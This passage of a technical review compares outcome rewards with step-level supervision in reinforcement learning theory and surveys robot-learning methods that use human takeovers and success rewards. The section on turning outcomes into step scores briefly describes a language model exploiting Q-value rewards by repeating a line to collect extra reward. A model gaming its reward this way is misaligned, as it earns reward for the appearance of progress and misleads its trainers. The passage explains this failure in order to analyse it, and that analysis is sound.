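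This argument suits the robot better than the language model. Once the plug is straight above the port, it hardly matters how the arm got there. For text, the usual definition of the situation includes every token written so far, so two solutions that have diverged never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that under this definition step coverage is essentially the same as trajectory coverage, and the advantage of their theorem disappears. One could treat all solutions that have reached 16 − 2x = 4 as the same situation, but the model and the reward functions would then have to ignore how each one got there.

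The basic version of the method also needs data that cover every policy the learner might choose, since errors in the fitted rewards could make a bad policy look good. Jia and colleagues show that a pessimistic version, which scores each policy using the least favourable model that still fits the data, needs the data to cover only the best policy.

### When one wrong step spoils the result

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much efficiency is lost when a learner sees only the total reward. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1 and the total is their sum, learning from the total alone is less efficient by a factor of T than learning from each reward. They prove a matching lower bound, so no method can avoid this loss in general.

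The answer changes if the result is a product of step scores, so that an attempt scores 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. Ren and Xie prove that a learner may then need on the order of 2ᵀ recorded attempts, even when C is a small constant and every action has a predictable effect. If the recorded policy picks at random between a right and a wrong action at each of 20 steps, only about one attempt in a million succeeds. The rest score 0 whether they contain one mistake or 20, so the learner can infer almost nothing from them about which steps were good. With step labels, it could identify the right actions after a few attempts.

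Many reasoning tasks resemble this case more than the sum, but a trained language model doesn't guess at random. It may solve a six-line problem often enough that comparing its successes with its failures is informative, though successes still become rare as the horizon grows. Ren and Xie also identify conditions on how step rewards combine that remove the exponential dependence on the horizon.

### Turning outcomes into step scores

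Many practical step scorers for mathematics use continuations, as in the algebra example, instead of fitted rewards. The choice of score matters, though. Let μ be the policy that writes the continuations. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and then following μ. In these terms, the advantage is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the expected total when μ acts from situation s onwards. Jia and colleagues prove that a learner can use the advantages of any policy as step rewards without changing which policy is best. The reason is that the advantages over a whole attempt add up, on average, to J(π) − J(μ). Since J(μ) is the same for every π, the policy with the highest sum of advantages also has the highest true reward.

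A two-step example proves that Q-functions do not have this property. The first action, left or right, earns nothing. After going left, the better second action earns 1 and the worse one earns 0. After going right, the better second action earns 2/3 and the worse one earns 1/2. The policy μ goes left and always takes the worse second action. A new learner that takes the better second action should go left.

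| First action | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

With Q-values as rewards, the learner goes right and loses a third of the available reward. The Q-value of the first step already includes the 1/2 that μ would collect later, and the second step's Q-value counts that reward again.

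In text, a learner can easily exploit this double counting by repeating itself. Line 1 of the algebra had a value of 0.75. Restating it leaves the chance of success at 0.75, so a learner rewarded with Q-values gets another 0.75 for each repetition, while one rewarded with advantages gets zero. Some failures in training with step scores have a similar cause.

The guarantee for advantages allows for estimation errors. The learner's shortfall is at most proportional to the product of the error in the estimated advantages, the horizon, and the square root of a coverage coefficient. Some choices of μ are still more useful than others. If μ almost never succeeds, nearly all its estimated advantages are zero, and the learner gets little more guidance than from the outcome alone.

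### When the learner must explore

The theorem on totals assumes that someone has already recorded suitable attempts. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that has to collect its own. The number of attempts its method needs depends on coverability, which is the best coverage coefficient that any single data set could achieve against all the policies under consideration. If coverability is small, outcome rewards are nearly as good as step rewards, though they require about T times as many attempts.

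If it is large, the difference can be exponential, even with only two steps. In the example that Chen and colleagues construct, the learner must find a hidden direction in a space of d dimensions. It picks a direction from a long list in the first step, and its choice fixes the situation in the second. Let x be the similarity between the chosen and the hidden direction, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. The average rewards are

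- first step: (1 + x + bonus)/3
- second step: (1 − x)/3

With one choice of parameters, the bonus is x − 2/3 when x is above 2/3, and zero otherwise. No other direction on the list has a similarity above 2/3 to the hidden one, so the bonus is positive only for the right choice.

| Choice | Similarity x | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | −0.2 | 0.267 | 0.400 | 0.667 |
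| Better | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.778 | 0 | 0.778 |

A learner that sees both rewards can tell when it is getting closer, and the number of attempts it needs grows roughly as d². If it sees only the total, it loses this clue, because the second reward exactly cancels the clue in the first. Every wrong choice then looks the same, as in the parity task, so the learner has to test the directions more or less one by one. For d = 100, the list can contain about 640 million directions.

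Fitting the step rewards first, as in the method for recorded data, can also leave a learner that explores stuck on a worse action. Chen and colleagues give a case in which the first step earns 0.20 whatever the learner does, and the second earns 0.20 for one action and 0.19 for the other. If the learner instead estimates 0 for the first step and 0.38 and 0.39 for the two actions at the second, it takes the second action and receives a total of 0.39, as it predicted. It never tries the first action, which would earn a total of 0.40 and reveal the mistake. Their method avoids this by estimating step rewards and long-term values together and favouring optimistic combinations.

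### Samples, computation and human effort

These results are compatible because each problem is hard for a different reason. The bound that Jia and colleagues prove depends on the number of candidates, N, only through its logarithm, because they assume that the learner can somehow find the best-fitting candidate. For 20-bit parity, the logarithm of 184,756 is only about 12, but gradient descent still has to search among those candidates. In the hidden-direction problem, the difficulty lies in the coefficient C. For any data set that covers every direction on the list, C is at least the number of directions on the list, so the bound is exponential there too. With step rewards, the learner can use the regular pattern in the rewards instead of covering the list. The 2ᵀ result of Ren and Xie has a small C but replaces the sum of rewards with a product, which the theorem excludes.

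Most of the theory of rewards leaves computation aside. Fitting a reward function by least squares is simple to state, but nobody can guarantee finding the best fit for a large neural network. Some researchers now study what training with outcome rewards does to transformers. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that it can lead them to reason, but only with the right data. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) examines models that train on a mixture of parity examples, some with intermediate steps and some without, before reinforcement learning, so they learn from both correct intermediate values and rewards.

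These proofs only partly address errors in the labels. Chen and colleagues, as well as Ren and Xie, allow random errors in the outcome that average out. Their guarantees do not cover an annotator who regularly approves fluent but false lines, because those errors do not average out. Altabaa and colleagues consider noisy traces, but they prove only that learning requires a minimum number of examples, which rises as noise hides more of the trace.

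An answer checker consistently misses mistakes that cancel each other out. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a model that writes out its thoughts before predicting whether a solution succeeded. If outcomes depend closely on the solution's steps and the solution offers no shortcut to the prediction, a model that predicts accurately must have thoughts that contain information about whether the steps are correct. If either condition fails, training on outcomes may teach the model nothing about individual steps.

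The bounds also count attempts, not the work of judging them. A six-line solution with a grade on every line counts as one attempt, although it may take six human judgements. For summed rewards, outcome supervision needs about T times as many attempts but only one judgement for each, so the number of judgements is roughly the same. The extra attempts take people almost no work if a program checks the answers, but on a robot they can also require extra resets.

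## Robot experiments that copy human corrections

DAgger requires more labels than people can realistically supply on a robot. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues calculate in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) that a 30-second task at 20 commands a second requires 600 labels for each attempt. The person also has to estimate each motor command without controlling the robot, which leads to wrong labels.

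Researchers have let people take over a robot's controls in the middle of an attempt. The simplest way to use these corrections is to add them to the demonstrations and train the policy to copy both. Corrections have usually improved robots more than the same amount of extra demonstration. Researchers still disagree about what to do with the parts of an attempt that the robot controlled.

### Taking over instead of labelling

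In one form of DAgger, the robot carries out either the expert's command or the learner's at every step, chosen by a weighted coin toss. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that a human driver experiences this as a lag in the steering and may overcorrect. In their method, Human-Gated DAgger, the driver therefore takes control at the first sign of danger and keeps it until the car is safe again, and the method adds only those steps to the training data.

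The HG-DAgger paper compared its method with DAgger and behaviour cloning on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. All three methods started from a policy trained to copy 10,000 expert actions, then added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned fastest and most steadily, while DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. On a real car with simulated obstacles, HG-DAgger's policy never hit anything or left the road. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The HG-DAgger and DAgger policies drove only about a kilometre each, so the difference between them may be chance.

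Mandlekar and colleagues warn that a policy retrained without the robot's own steps may behave quite differently from the old one and make new mistakes where nobody has corrected it. Their method, intervention-weighted regression (IWR), keeps those steps but draws half of the training examples from the human takeovers. If the person controlled 10% of the steps, each of those steps counts nine times as much as each of the robot's. They weight takeovers heavily because people tend to intervene at bottlenecks, such as inserting a coffee pod into its slot.

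Researchers tested IWR on a simulated arm that either threaded a rod through a ring or loaded a coffee machine. Operators began with 30 demonstrations, then recorded either 30 more or three rounds of takeovers with about as many human-controlled steps in total. On threading, success rose from 58% to 77% with more demonstrations, 75% with HG-DAgger and 87% with IWR. On the coffee machine, it rose from 52% to 65%, 70% and 88%, respectively. These figures are for the best saved version of each policy, which makes every method look better.

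On threading, corrections were better than demonstrations only when the policy was trained on them with IWR. The training method seems to have mattered more than which policy the operators were correcting, since IWR reached 87% on threading data that operators had collected while correcting HG-DAgger's policies.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, also use the timing of each takeover. Their system, Sirius, gives takeovers half the total training weight, as IWR does, but gives no weight to the 15 steps before each one. Those steps last about two seconds, the time their operator took to react to a mistake. Each takeover therefore also serves as a negative label for the steps before it. Demonstrations keep the share they would have without weighting.

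Suppose that demonstrations make up 20% of the recorded steps, takeovers 10%, the steps just before takeovers 5%, and the robot's other steps 65%. The methods would give them these shares of the training:

| Method | Demonstrations | Takeovers | Steps just before a takeover | Robot's other steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 20% | 10% | 5% | 65% |
| HG-DAgger | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| IWR | 11% | 50% | 3% | 36% |
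| Sirius | 20% | 50% | 0% | 30% |

Sirius did better than IWR after three rounds on two simulated and two real tasks. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues report gains of 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot over the best earlier methods. In simulation, performance fell when they treated the steps before a takeover like any other robot steps. Keeping only the 500 attempts with the most human intervention, 15% to 30% of the total, worked at least as well as keeping everything. One operator supplied the takeovers for each task, so the two-second window may not suit other people.

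### Going back before going forward

With these methods, operators usually push the task forward from wherever the robot got stuck. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, tell them to go back first. They divide a takeover into two segments:

- A **recovery segment** returns the robot to a situation like those the demonstrations pass through before that point in the task.
- A **corrective segment** brings it to a situation like those the demonstrations pass through afterwards.

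Both are corrections in the wider sense. With the jammed plug, an operator could recover by putting the connector back on the table, then grip it straight and insert it. The data would then include a straight grip.

RaC has two rules for operators. The first is to recover and then correct, so that every takeover contains both segments. To help, the operator's screen shows a heatmap of where the grippers moved during the demonstrations. The second is to end the episode after the takeover. Otherwise, the robot would begin the next sub-task from a situation that a person had set up and that it might not reach alone. DAgger's bound similarly requires that the expert is rarely in control. Stopping early also leaves more of the budget for the early sub-tasks, on which the later ones depend.

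Recovery undoes progress, but Hu and colleagues argue that going back is easier to learn than going forward. A robot can start inserting a hanger from many positions, but the hanger has to enter the collar precisely. A policy that can get back to a good starting position can also try again. If a policy completes a sub-task on 60% of its tries, can recover from every failure, and is no more likely to fail after failing once, it would complete the sub-task within three tries 94% of the time. The shirt-hanging task has five sub-tasks, so success on the whole task would rise from 8% to 72%. The benefit is smaller for real robots because they also drop things out of reach.

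People seldom demonstrate recoveries unless asked to. Hu and colleagues sampled DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.7% of episodes. In their simulated task, when operators did not follow the first rule, the ratio of recovery steps to correction steps was about 1:3 and fell to 1:10 in later rounds. When operators followed the rule, the ratio stayed between 1:1 and 1:2.

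### Five hours and 89 hours

Hu and colleagues tested RaC on a two-armed robot that hung up a shirt, snapped a lid onto an airtight container, or packed a burger into a takeaway box. They made further comparisons on a simulated assembly task. They first trained a policy on demonstrations, then repeatedly collected human takeovers and retrained it. The training data consisted of the demonstrations, the human-controlled segments, and any attempts the robot completed without help.

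They compared RaC with HG-DAgger and with additional full demonstrations, using the same amount of recorded data for each. Full demonstrations took so much work to collect that the real-robot comparison with them covers only the shirt task. On that task, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as full demonstrations. HG-DAgger did better than full demonstrations but worse than RaC. In simulation, ending the episode after a takeover improved results even when operators ignored the first rule.

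With 5 hours of data, RaC hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. Hu and colleagues compare this with the 75% achieved by ALOHA Unleashed, an earlier system from another laboratory. ALOHA Unleashed learned from 5,345 demonstrations of the task, or about 89 hours if each took a minute, which is 18 times as much data. The claim that RaC reduces the data needed by an order of magnitude depends on this comparison. In their own laboratory, Hu and colleagues measured a reduction of "at least" twofold.

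Hu and colleagues copied the earlier task closely, down to the child-size polo shirts and hanger, but used different robots and networks. The earlier system may have needed fewer than 89 hours to reach 75%, but the 89 hours also exclude another 3,313 demonstrations of a messier version of the task that ALOHA Unleashed trained on. The two success rates are statistically indistinguishable, since the 95% confidence interval for 78.3% of 60 trials, about 66% to 87%, includes 75%.

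A third system, GR-3, used 116 hours of data and is even harder to compare. Its developers reported average progress through the task, so Hu and colleagues estimated its success rate, about 64%, by measuring the bars in a published diagram. Its robot also had to turn its base to reach the clothes rack.

### Do more recoveries cause more success?

Hu and colleagues also report that success rises linearly with the number of recoveries a policy makes, and they compare this to language models answering better when they reason for longer. But each point in their figure is the policy from a different training round, so the policy changes along with the number of recoveries. The figure plots each policy's success rate against the average number of recoveries in its successful attempts.

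Later policies had trained on more data of every kind, which may have made them both better at inserting hangers and more inclined to recover. The two numbers would then rise together even if recoveries contributed little. An early policy may also have tried to recover just as often but failed, and the figure would omit those recoveries because it counts only successful attempts.

A better test would take one trained policy, stop some attempts at the first failure, allow one or two retries in others, and compare the success rates. Another useful measure would be the share of a single policy's successes that included a recovery, because most of those attempts would presumably have failed without it. In simulation, RaC's successful attempts lasted longer on average than those of the other methods. This is consistent with the policy retrying, but we can't tell from it how many successes depended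 on retries.

### A hundred corrections or a hundred demonstrations

In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison between human corrections and extra demonstrations. They used eight tasks and three kinds of robot, including a two-armed robot on wheels that made popcorn and put books into storage. For each task, they trained a base policy, then added either 100 more demonstrations or 100 attempts with human takeovers, collected over four rounds. From those attempts, they kept only the human-controlled steps, as in HG-DAgger.

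The base policies succeeded 25.6% of the time on average. More demonstrations raised this to 58.3%, and corrections raised it to 93.9%. On the six real tasks, with 25 trials per policy, the advantage of corrections ranged from 20 percentage points (popcorn and preparing breakfast) to 44 points (inserting a peg).

The advantage was 37 and 60 points on the two simulated tasks, where the extra demonstrations either hardly helped or did harm. The demonstrations lowered success from 40% to 30% when the task was to open a fridge and pick up a radio. The simulated tasks are also less like ordinary teaching, because a planning program produced all the expert's movements and a person decided only when the program should take over.

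In simulation, Ai and colleagues also collected 100 corrected attempts in a single batch, without updating the policy between attempts. This raised success on the fridge task from 40% to 80%, compared with 90% for four rounds. When the task was picking up strawberries, success rose from 53% to 89%, compared with 93% for four rounds. Mandlekar and colleagues had similarly found that, with IWR, a single batch did about as well as three rounds on threading and about 7% worse on the coffee machine. Repeated retraining is central to DAgger's proof, but most of the gain in these experiments came without it.

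### Which parts of an attempt to copy

Recent projects differ in which steps they train on. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a model for tabletop tasks, keeps only the human-controlled steps from successful attempts and gives them the same weight as demonstrations. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system that learns across 96 robots and stores whole attempts. Its version of HG-DAgger copies a chunk of actions only if a person supplied every action in it. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) uses whole attempts, with extra weight on the takeovers, to train a robot to fold boxes. It reports that this worked better than using whole attempts alone or takeovers alone.

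Two other papers used fixed data to compare copying whole corrected attempts with copying only the human takeovers. *Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested a wheeled robot on folding a cardboard box and hanging up a jacket, with 60 successful corrected attempts collected per task in each of two rounds. Average task progress rose from 7% to 80% when the policy copied whole attempts, and to 70% when it copied only the takeovers. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) found the reverse on five simulated tasks. Copying only the human-controlled steps gave an average success rate of 92%, and adding the robot's own steps with Sirius's weights reduced this to 80%.

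The table gives final success rates in per cent, except in the last row, which gives task progress.

| Study | Task | Human-controlled steps only | Robot's steps too, equal weights | Robot's steps too, more weight on takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandlekar and colleagues | Threading, simulated | 75 | 75 | 87 |
| Mandlekar and colleagues | Coffee machine, simulated | 70 | – | 88 |
| Ai and colleagues | Fridge and radio, simulated | 90 | 88 | 72 |
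| Ai and colleagues | Strawberries, simulated | 93 | 11 | 79 |
| Li and colleagues | Average of five tasks, simulated | 92 | – | 80 |
| Liu, Tao and colleagues | Box and jacket, real | 70 | 80 | – |

The danger of copying the robot's steps is clearest in the strawberry task, where equal weights reduced success from the base policy's 53% to 11%. Ai and colleagues attribute this to the policy copying its own poor behaviour. Success did not fall in the same way on the fridge task, possibly because it used a large pretrained model while the strawberry policy learned from task data alone, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

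Training on whole attempts, rather than on the human takeovers alone, may help most when the demonstrations come from a different set-up. In *Pixel-UMI*, people recorded the demonstrations with grippers worn on their own hands. Those recordings contain movements but not the robot commands that would produce them, so even the robot-controlled parts of an attempt added new information. The box-folding team had collected its original data in cages and its takeovers without them. The team says that training on takeovers alone made the policy worse by letting it exploit this irrelevant difference.

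This explanation doesn't cover IWR, which benefited from the robot's steps even though all its data came from one simulator. IWR used much smaller networks than the recent systems, and its policies received the exact positions of objects instead of camera images. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so researchers still have to find the best rule for a new task by trial and error.

### Relabelling the robot's old attempts

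SeRA, a method by Li and colleagues, revives DAgger's original idea of labelling the situations that the robot reached by itself. Later versions of the policy supply the labels, so the method requires no extra human work.

1. The system stores what the robot observed and did while it was in control.
2. After further rounds of training, it runs the later versions of the policy on each stored observation.
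3. If there are at least ten later versions and their actions nearly agree, it accepts the latest version's action as a new label.
4. It trains the policy to act within a certain distance of the new label instead of matching it exactly. The permitted distance is the gap between the new label and what the robot originally did.

Suppose the robot once moved its gripper 10 mm to the left, and later versions of its policy agree on 4 mm to the left. The difference is 6 mm, so any movement within 6 mm of the later choice is acceptable, from 10 mm left to 2 mm right. This is a weak label, but it allows for the possibility that the later versions all share an error. The new labels apply what the policy learned from later corrections to situations it met earlier, without any new human judgement.

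Both safeguards were essential. On a simulated three-piece assembly task, SeRA succeeded 98.9% of the time. Success fell to 9.5% without the agreement check and to 36.3% with nearly exact copying of the new labels. Without any relabelling, it still succeeded 97.1% of the time. Across the four tasks in this test, relabelling added between 1.5 and 4.5 percentage points, a small gain compared with the damage that bad labels could do.

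The effect was larger on a real robot that picked two tomatoes and put them in a bowl. With the same human feedback, SeRA succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 8 for a policy that learned only from chunks in which a person controlled every step. A version that also used the human actions in partly human chunks, but without relabelling, succeeded in 12 trials, so half of the gain did not come from relabelling. With so few trials, the difference between 12 and 16 could easily be due to chance.

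The simulated results also depend on an unusually good teacher, a program that always acted optimally and took over whenever the robot's action differed too much from its own. The later policies that supplied the labels had therefore learned from corrections that contained no human delays or mistakes.

### What an equal budget leaves out

These experiments use different measures to equalize the amount of data. Mandlekar and colleagues matched the number of human-controlled steps, Hu and colleagues the number of recorded frames, and Ai and colleagues the number of attempts. None of these counts reflects the time a person spends watching the robot. In the first round of box folding in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, takeovers made up about 30% of the data. At that rate, an hour of takeovers requires more than three hours of a person's attention.

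RaC's budget also excludes attempts that the robot completes alone, even though they join the training data. Once a policy succeeds three times out of four, there are about three uncounted attempts for each corrected one, and an operator has to be ready to intervene in all of them. Halving the data could therefore reduce working hours by much less than half, or not at all.

The comparisons with demonstrations also change two things at once, because corrections, unlike ordinary demonstrations, start from the robot's own mistakes and include recoveries. To separate the two, operators could stage failures during demonstrations and then recover from them. Hu and colleagues argue that staged failures may not resemble the ones a policy produces, but they did not test this. They also did not compare RaC with demonstrations that contain random disturbances. Zhang and colleagues found that such demonstrations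 could match more interactive methods in simulation.

None of these experiments compares corrections with step labels. Sirius uses the timing of a takeover as a kind of label, but its policy also copies the operator's actions. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need a group of operators who stop the robot and mark the bad step without steering the robot.

Behaviour cloning also does not account for how well an attempt went. If a person inserts the plug smoothly in one recording and needs three recoveries in another, both count as equally good examples. The training does not reward the policy for needing fewer recoveries or for working faster than its operator.

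## Robot experiments that combine corrections with a reward for success

Reinforcement learning can give a robot an incentive to improve, which copying does not. The policy learns by trial and error to earn more reward. The reward may be only a yes or no at the end of each attempt, and a person can still take over partway through.

Some of these experiments train robots on the same task with corrections alone, with a success reward alone, and with both, which is the closest robotics comes to directly comparing corrections with outcome supervision. On difficult assembly tasks, combining the two has worked far better than using either alone. But the best-known method failed on several tasks when other groups tried it, and in a study of 96 robots, success labels led to large gains without any new corrections.

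### How HIL-SERL learns

Luo and colleagues first posted their system, HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning), in 2024.

1. An operator collects examples for an image classifier that recognises success. The robot gets a reward when the classifier detects success and nothing otherwise, apart from a small penalty for gripper movements in tasks that involve grasping.
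2. The operator's demonstrations go into a store called the demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises, and its own steps go into a second buffer.
4. When the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller for moving objects in three dimensions. These steps go into both buffers.
5. Meanwhile, a learning program draws half of each training batch from each buffer, updates the policy, and regularly sends the new version to the robot.

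The learning program does not train the policy to match the operator's actions. It trains a Q-function to estimate future reward, and then shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. For each recorded step, it moves Q(s, a) closer to

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward on that step, s′ is the next situation, a′ is what the current policy would do there, and γ is a number slightly below 1. This works whoever chose the recorded action, so the program can learn from demonstrations, takeovers and attempts by older versions of the policy. Learning of this kind is called off-policy.

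The factor γ makes early success worth more. If γ is 0.97, a reward of 1 is worth 0.54 when it is 20 steps away and 0.30 when it is 40 steps away. Training therefore favors finishing quickly, even though the classifier only checks whether the task is complete.

In the cable task, the Q-function can in principle trace the jam back to the crooked grip at step 120. Attempts with a crooked grip fail more often, so the situations that follow it get lower values, and eventually the grip does too. But if the operator rescues every jam, all the recorded attempts end in success, and the Q-function may overestimate the value of a crooked grip. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly using long takeovers that finish the task, because these inflate the value estimates and can make training unstable. In their experience, the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise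 let the robot explore.

### The same corrections, copied or rewarded

Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, which copies the human-controlled steps. Both methods had the same number of demonstrations and attempts, and a similar number of interventions per attempt. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks and sub-tasks, while HG-DAgger averaged 49.7%. HIL-SERL took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 for HG-DAgger. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours per task, except for fitting a timing belt over two pulleys, which took 6 hours.

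These averages include two tasks in which interventions were impractical, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, so the comparison there was with behaviour cloning from demonstrations alone. Without those two tasks, the copying policies average 54%. Their success rate also varied widely between tasks, from 95% for pressing a cable into a clip to 2% for the timing belt, while the policies trained with a reward reached 100% on both.

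On two of the assembly tasks, Luo and colleagues also tested the success reward without corrections. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Training | Inserting a memory card | Fitting a car dashboard panel |
|---|---|---|
| Copying 200 demonstrations | 12 | 35 |
| Copying demonstrations and corrections (HG-DAgger) | 29 | 41 |
| Success reward with 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48 | 0 |
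| Success reward with 20–30 demonstrations and corrections (HIL-SERL) | 100 | 100 |

Corrections raised the success rate by 17 and 6 percentage points when robots learned by copying, but by 52 and 100 points when they learned from reward. Without corrections, the policy trained on reward never succeeded at the dashboard task, which requires two arms to grasp a panel, lift it and line up several pins at once. Corrections are not always necessary, since the policy for flipping an object reached 100% success with only the reward and 200 demonstrations.

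HIL-SERL also learned from the steps that the robot controlled, which HG-DAgger discards, so part of the difference between the two may come from HIL-SERL having more data.

### RECAP and the π∗0.6 model

HIL-SERL trains a separate policy for each task, starting from little more than a network that can already process images. RECAP applies a similar combination of corrections and reward to a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues describe the method and the model they trained with it. Their company, Physical Intelligence, announced both in November 2025, and the paper appeared at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in 2026.

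RECAP stands for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". After the model has trained on demonstrations of a task, each round has four steps.

1. The robot attempts the task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator also takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the attempts so far to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts get a large penalty.
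3. The software compares the predictions before and after each of the robot's actions and marks the action as positive or negative.
4. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input. When the robot later works on its own, the input always contains "Advantage: positive".

Each step costs one point, so a value of −100 means about 100 steps to go. The advantage of the actions over the next N steps is

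(rewards over the N steps) + (value afterwards) − (value before)

Suppose the value is −100 just before the robot grips the cable. Ten steps later, after a straight grip, it is −88. The advantage is −10 − 88 + 100 = 2, because the robot made 12 steps' worth of progress in 10. After a crooked grip, which often leads to a jam, the value might be −150, which gives an advantage of −60. Advantages above a threshold set for each task count as positive.

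RECAP produces step labels from outcomes, much as continuations do for a line of algebra. Because a robot cannot rewind, the value function has to generalise from other attempts that passed through similar situations. The value function can give a crooked grip a lower value only if the tilt is visible in the camera images. A blog post by Physical Intelligence (2025) gives a similar example, in which a robot grasps an espresso machine's portafilter at the wrong angle and has trouble only when it tries to insert the portafilter.

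### Why RECAP always marks corrections as good

Amin and colleagues marked every saved human takeover as positive, although the value function could have graded these too. They wanted the policy to treat corrections as good actions, as DAgger does. Grading the takeovers could discard useful examples. If an operator takes 40 careful steps to free a plug and the value function predicted 30, the takeover could be marked negative even if it contains the only recorded escape from that jam.

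When the policy learns from corrections, it also learns the operator's hesitations and detours as good behaviour. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always act optimally and that taking over can disrupt the robot's work. In their view, corrections help fix large mistakes and find actions the robot would not discover alone, but the robot still needs to make its own attempts and learn from its successes and failures. Physical Intelligence adds that the operator's timing and skill limit the quality of a correction. It expects corrections to work well for obvious mistakes, but expects the robot to need practice to become fast and consistent.

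### Laundry, boxes and espresso

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a two-armed robot that folded laundry, assembled and labelled cardboard boxes, and made espresso drinks. They compared the final model with the same model after training on demonstrations of each task. On espresso and a varied mix of laundry, the final model more than doubled the number of successes per hour and cut the failure rate by about half. Its success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In one run, the robot made espresso for 13 hours.

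These gains combine the effects of corrections, practice and additional data. To separate them, Amin and colleagues trained a version on demonstrations and corrections but not the robot's unassisted attempts, and it did worse at folding T-shirts and shorts. They report that the relative value of corrections and unassisted attempts depends on the task, and that using both generally worked best. But they did not test the effect of removing only the corrections.

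Two of their experiments used no corrections. In one, the robot folded T-shirts in two rounds of 300 attempts, and its successes per hour rose by 50% overall. The first round brought the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly improved speed. This fits the company's view that robots get faster through practice.

The other experiment fits that view less well. Amin and colleagues laid out each T-shirt in a way that the earlier policy often folded wrongly, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. A misplaced collar is an obvious mistake, and success labels were enough to remove it. The earlier policy presumably folded some shirts correctly, so the robot had some good folds to learn from.

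### Tasks on which HIL-SERL failed

Three groups ran HIL-SERL in 2026 as a baseline for their own methods, and all found tasks on which it never succeeded. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) had a robot route a cable around a cylinder and plug in its end. After 45 minutes of training, HIL-SERL scored 0% with either two or three cameras. Their residual method scored 88% with two cameras and 100% with three.

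A residual method keeps an existing policy fixed and learns a small adjustment to each of its actions. Here the fixed policy had learned from 20 demonstrations and, before residual training, succeeded in 46% of trials with two cameras and 70% with three. Training therefore began with frequent successes, whereas HIL-SERL had to learn the whole task. A residual method without human interventions never succeeded on the cable task, even with 100 demonstrations, so a good starting policy was not enough by itself.

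*ReF-HIL* reports the reverse of the original result. When every method had the same 20 demonstrations, HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL on all five tasks. Its success rate was 87%, against 17% for HIL-SERL, at pushing a T-shaped block into place, and 5% against 0% at both inserting a plug and routing a two-branched cable. The paper's own method succeeded 92% to 100% of the time.

Limited training time may explain much of this reversal. The experiments were designed for short training, and the new method needed 18 to 63 minutes to reach 90% success on each task. HIL-SERL originally took at least an hour per task. Copying can produce a usable policy from a few examples, while a Q-function first has to learn which situations lead to success. The groups also had more reason to tune their own methods than to tune HIL-SERL. Still, the results suggest that a success reward does not reliably improve on copying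 when robot time is short.

### The replacement action and the warning

Like Sirius, Res-HIL treats a takeover as an example to copy and as a sign that the steps before it were going wrong. It trains the adjustment to reproduce the operator's action and subtracts a small penalty from the reward for the three steps before a takeover. Iavorskaia and colleagues removed each part in turn on an easy task, putting a peg in a hole.

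| Version of Res-HIL | Success rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 8 minutes |
| No penalty before takeovers | 92% | 30 minutes, still improving or unstable |
| No copying of human actions | 20% | 30 minutes, still improving or unstable |

The replacement action mattered far more than the penalty, though the penalty saved a lot of time. This is rare evidence on how a correction differs from a step label, but it comes from one easy task, and the penalty is a crude label. It covers only three steps, which is less than half a second at seven commands a second, so it would miss the crooked grip in the cable example.

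Copying can also hold a policy back later in training. The method in *ReF-HIL* learns which actions are close to what a person would do in each situation. Training pulls the policy back if it leaves this range, but within the range the policy can change freely to increase reward. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the human-derived action even within the range, success at routing the two-branched cable was 45% after about 70 minutes, compared with 90% without the penalty. Early in training, the need for interventions had fallen at a similar rate in both versions. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

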